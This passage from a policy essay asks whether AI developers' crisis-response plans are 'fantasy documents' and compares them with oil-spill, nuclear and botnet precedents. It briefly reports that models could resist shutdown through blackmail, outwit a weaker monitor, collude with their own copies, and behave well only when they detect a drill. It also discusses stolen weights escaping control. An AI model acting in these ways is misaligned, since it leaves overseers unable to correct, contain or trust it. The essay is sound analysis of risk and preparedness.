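This is real experience, and it is more encouraging than the record of skimming oil. But police knew which servers to seize and could arrest some of the people involved. Defenders against an AI-run botnet might have nobody to arrest, and the system might change its methods within minutes of the first seizure. A planner could reasonably cite Emotet as evidence that governments can cooperate to disrupt a botnet, but citing it as evidence that they could permanently remove an AI system from the internet would be an apparent affinity.

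### A hazard that can act against the response

Unlike spilled oil, an AI system might hide from the people trying to contain it. In its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns that models could "resist shutdown" and use blackmail to keep running, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026).

Responders have faced opponents before. A hacker adapts to the defence, and an enemy could have aimed nuclear missiles at the areas where Americans meant to shelter. With AI, the new problem is that the opponent might be inside the responders' own tools. Collman and colleagues asked what would monitor Google DeepMind's most capable model. That model might outwit a weaker monitor or cooperate with a copy of itself. Drills are also less informative, because a model that behaves well in an exercise may have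 detected that it is an exercise.

Another difference is that a tanker holds a fixed amount of oil, while anyone who has a model's weights can make perfect copies of them. If responders had a 99% chance of finding each copy, and finding one didn't help them find another, they would find all of 100 copies about 37% of the time and all of 500 copies less than 1% of the time. In practice, one clue might lead to many copies, and the most capable models need a great deal of computing power, which limits where anyone could run them.

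Responders may not have to find every copy of a stolen model, just as vaccination can stop an outbreak while some of the virus survives. The equivalent for AI would be to fix the security flaws that the copies exploit and to keep the copies off powerful computers. A plan to do this would be more credible than a promise to recall the model.

AI also changes faster than the hazards Clarke studied. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI models had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while legislation moved very slowly. If a dangerous ability doubled every six months, a company that reviewed its plan once a year, as American airports must, would end the year with a plan written for a system a quarter as capable as its current one.

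More frequent reviews would help only if the company noticed each change. OpenAI's 2023 policy called for new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Collman and colleagues objected that nobody knows whether a dangerous ability could appear after a smaller increase. But AI can also improve the defence, and Hugging Face used it to analyse the July attack in hours.

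### Whom the plans reassure

Developers write their plans partly for regulators, but Collman and colleagues suspect a further motive. They argue that an honest estimate of the total risk would discourage investors and lead policymakers to ask whether the companies should exist at all. They offer no internal documents as proof, so this remains a plausible suspicion. Mengesha explains vague policies in more ordinary terms, arguing that precise commitments limit what managers can do later and weaken the company's position with regulators and competitors.

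The policies also affect what companies do. OpenAI's policy required it to slow work on Astra in August. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, an early assessment of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, judged them beneficial on balance despite their gaps. A document can reassure the public and still restrain the company that wrote it, so the critic's claim that the policies reassure the public, though true, proves little without the claim about promises.

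### Companies that warn of catastrophe themselves

Probably the best reply to this argument is that AI companies often emphasize the risk of catastrophe, whereas Alyeska called a large spill highly unlikely. Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. In the same essay he admitted, as TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* (2026) reported, that "we still only understand a tiny fraction of what goes on inside these models."

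On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued that even an AI designed to follow human instructions could become hard to control if people could no longer understand its decisions. According to Business Standard, they proposed that developers put safeguards in place before their systems cross each of a series of limits.

Anthropic's prospectus, made public in October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors. Those pages cover ordinary business problems, such as the supply of chips, as well as existential risk, though Tom's Hardware wrote that nearly a third of the prospectus dealt with existential risk. Anthropic states that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also concedes that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and protect them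 properly. In an earlier draft, it wrote that a model's awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

A company can admit that a disaster is possible and still claim it could manage one. American officials never denied that nuclear war would be terrible, but they still planned to evacuate 150 million people. Amodei's warning about a botnet therefore doesn't by itself take Anthropic's plans outside Clarke's definition of a fantasy document. The admission that safeguards may fail does count against that label, because the company is no longer promising control.

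Where a company makes the admission also matters. LILCO admitted the limits of its evacuation plan in a legal filing, and Anthropic put its frankest sentences in a document for investors. American companies must disclose serious risks when they sell shares, and a clear warning makes it harder for disappointed shareholders to sue. A hospital administrator who wants to know what would happen after the theft of a model is unlikely to read a prospectus. Still, Anthropic's main safety policy says that the company cannot make guarantees.

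Candour about danger can also reassure people. SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic presented the sale of its shares as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that Anthropic also suggested it was the company best placed to deal with them. Understanding a danger is some evidence of honesty but weak evidence of the ability to respond, yet a reader may conclude that people who understand the danger so well must be able to handle it.

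Quartz described an essay Amodei published in January 2026 as partly a "positioning statement". Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, more bluntly called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained instead that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Both complaints could be right, because the essay was written for the public and the prospectus for investors.

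Marketing is an incomplete explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has worked at Anthropic, wrote that he believed the company was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." A marketing department would be unlikely to choose that sentence. Anthropic has also delayed a training run, which costs more than publishing an essay.

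In his 2010 commentary for the University of Chicago Press, Clarke complained that nobody openly discussed the full risks of pumping oil in dangerous places. He thought an honest discussion would require oil companies to tell the public that it must bear the cost. AI companies have been much more open about the danger than oil companies were, but they have said less about what a response would fail to save and who would pay for it.

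### Whether plans should count in favour of development

A regulator who gives a company credit for an empty plan will underestimate the risk, as the BP case showed. The critic's conclusion is sound to that extent, whether or not "fantasy" is the right word. If a plan contains no commitments about a stolen model, it gives no reason to believe that anyone could deal with one.

But even if a regulator sets the plan aside, the developer can still argue that its prevention is good enough or that the benefits outweigh the remaining danger. Amodei, for example, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. These arguments are open to dispute, but they are separate from whether a response would work.

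Ignoring a whole plan because one part is empty would also be a mistake. OpenAI has stopped models on its own computers, so its thirty-minute rule deserves some credit for incidents there. Regulators could give credit only for events that responders have good reason to think they can handle.

### The three kinds of catastrophe

The word "fantasy" fits some parts of AI planning much better than others. The judgements in the table apply Clarke's definition, but he did not make them.

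| Catastrophe | What responders could probably do | What they have little reason to promise | Is "fantasy document" fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic or chemical attack | Detect illness, treat patients, slow the spread of a disease | That an engineered virus would behave like a natural one | Not for developers, who mostly promise prevention |
| Cyberattack on essential services | Restore one or a few utilities | That specialists could help hundreds of victims at once | Usually not, though a plan could be a bad one |
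| Loss of control | Stop a system on the developer's own computers | That anyone could find every copy elsewhere | Yes, for any plan that promises to regain control of a system at large |

Biological and chemical plans draw on the most experience, including failures. After members of a cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, about 5,000 people went to hospital. Some of the staff who treated them became ill because nobody had decontaminated the patients first. Hospitals can buy equipment and train for this. A government plan would come closer to a fantasy if it promised to contain a highly contagious engineered virus but relied on assumptions from influenza, as Britain mistakenly did with COVID-19.

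In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by going to substations and switching the equipment back on by hand. An AI-driven attack could be much larger, and some modern grids may have fewer staff who can work without computers. But a utility can test whether its staff can do this by running part of its network by hand for a day. If its planners have run that test and know how many substations they can staff, they have an operational plan for an attack on that many substations.

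There is almost no experience of responding to a loss of control that extends beyond the developer's own network. Gruetzemacher proposes infrastructure shutdowns as a last resort for the worst cases and does not promise that they would bring the system under control. If officials advertised a national kill switch as protection against any escaped system, their plan would be much closer to what Clarke meant by a fantasy document.

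### When no plan would work

An operator that cannot write a workable plan can stop, scale down, spend more on prevention, build the missing capacity, or disclose the danger and ask people to accept it.

The precedent for stopping is the Shoreham nuclear plant, which LILCO gave up after finishing it. Long Islanders paid for the plant in their electricity bills for decades, but dismantling the reactor did remove the risk of a meltdown.

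An AI company that stopped would remove less danger, because its competitors could continue. In *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026), Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, says that if the United States stopped, China might go ahead. Amodei has considered a global pause but thinks an agreement is unlikely. This competition is a good reason for governments to negotiate common rules, but it doesn't make any company's response plan more workable.

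Pausing training also takes money. Anthropic once promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but Collman and colleagues noticed that it had deleted this promise by 2025. It has since agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceX's AI business, under terms that run into 2029. But Mowshowitz notes that it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could probably survive a pause of some months. Losing customers to a rival with a newer model would be a bigger worry for the company.

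Scaling down is a less drastic choice. In 1987 LILCO asked to run Shoreham at a quarter of full power while the dispute continued. A reactor at lower power produces less heat after a shutdown, which gives people more time to act in an accident. An AI developer could run fewer agents at once, keep them off the internet, or delay using a new model to build the next one, as Anthropic has begun to do for 14 days. These limits are useful if responders can handle the smaller system. Otherwise they only make a catastrophe less likely.

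Prevention is usually the cheapest choice, but it would have to work for a very long time. Mengesha doubts that even 99% reliability would guarantee containment. One company's good record is not enough, because every developer has to avoid a catastrophe year after year. To use invented figures, if each of twelve developers independently had a 99% chance of avoiding one in any given year, the chance that all twelve would do so for ten years would be 0.99^120, or about 30%.

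An operator could instead try to build the capacity it lacks. Military planners sometimes develop abilities that would be useful in many wars, without trying to predict the next one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) applies this approach to AI. Useful abilities might include running a power grid by hand, making vaccines quickly, or cutting off a data centre within minutes. Each would help in several kinds of emergency and can be tested before one happens.

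Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. A government body would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, utilities and agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They could then find out in advance if two of them were relying on the same specialists, as the oil companies in the Gulf relied on the same contractor. Companies with better plans might receive more lenient regulation, and a company that failed to act as promised would forfeit a bond.

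Rewarding good plans could recreate the problem Clarke described. A company that wants lenient regulation has a reason to write a confident plan, and a panel of experts may struggle to tell confidence from ability. The bond helps, but a company could keep its bond by doing exactly what it promised, even if that had no effect. The registry would work better if companies also had to demonstrate their main abilities, as deepwater drillers had to demonstrate their capping equipment.

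Finally, an operator can admit that no response would work and ask people to accept the risk. This is the most honest course if the operator intends to go ahead, and sometimes people will agree because they want the benefits or the danger is remote. Suffolk County's residents had elected representatives who could refuse for them. Anthropic's investors can refuse by not buying shares, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm will never own shares.
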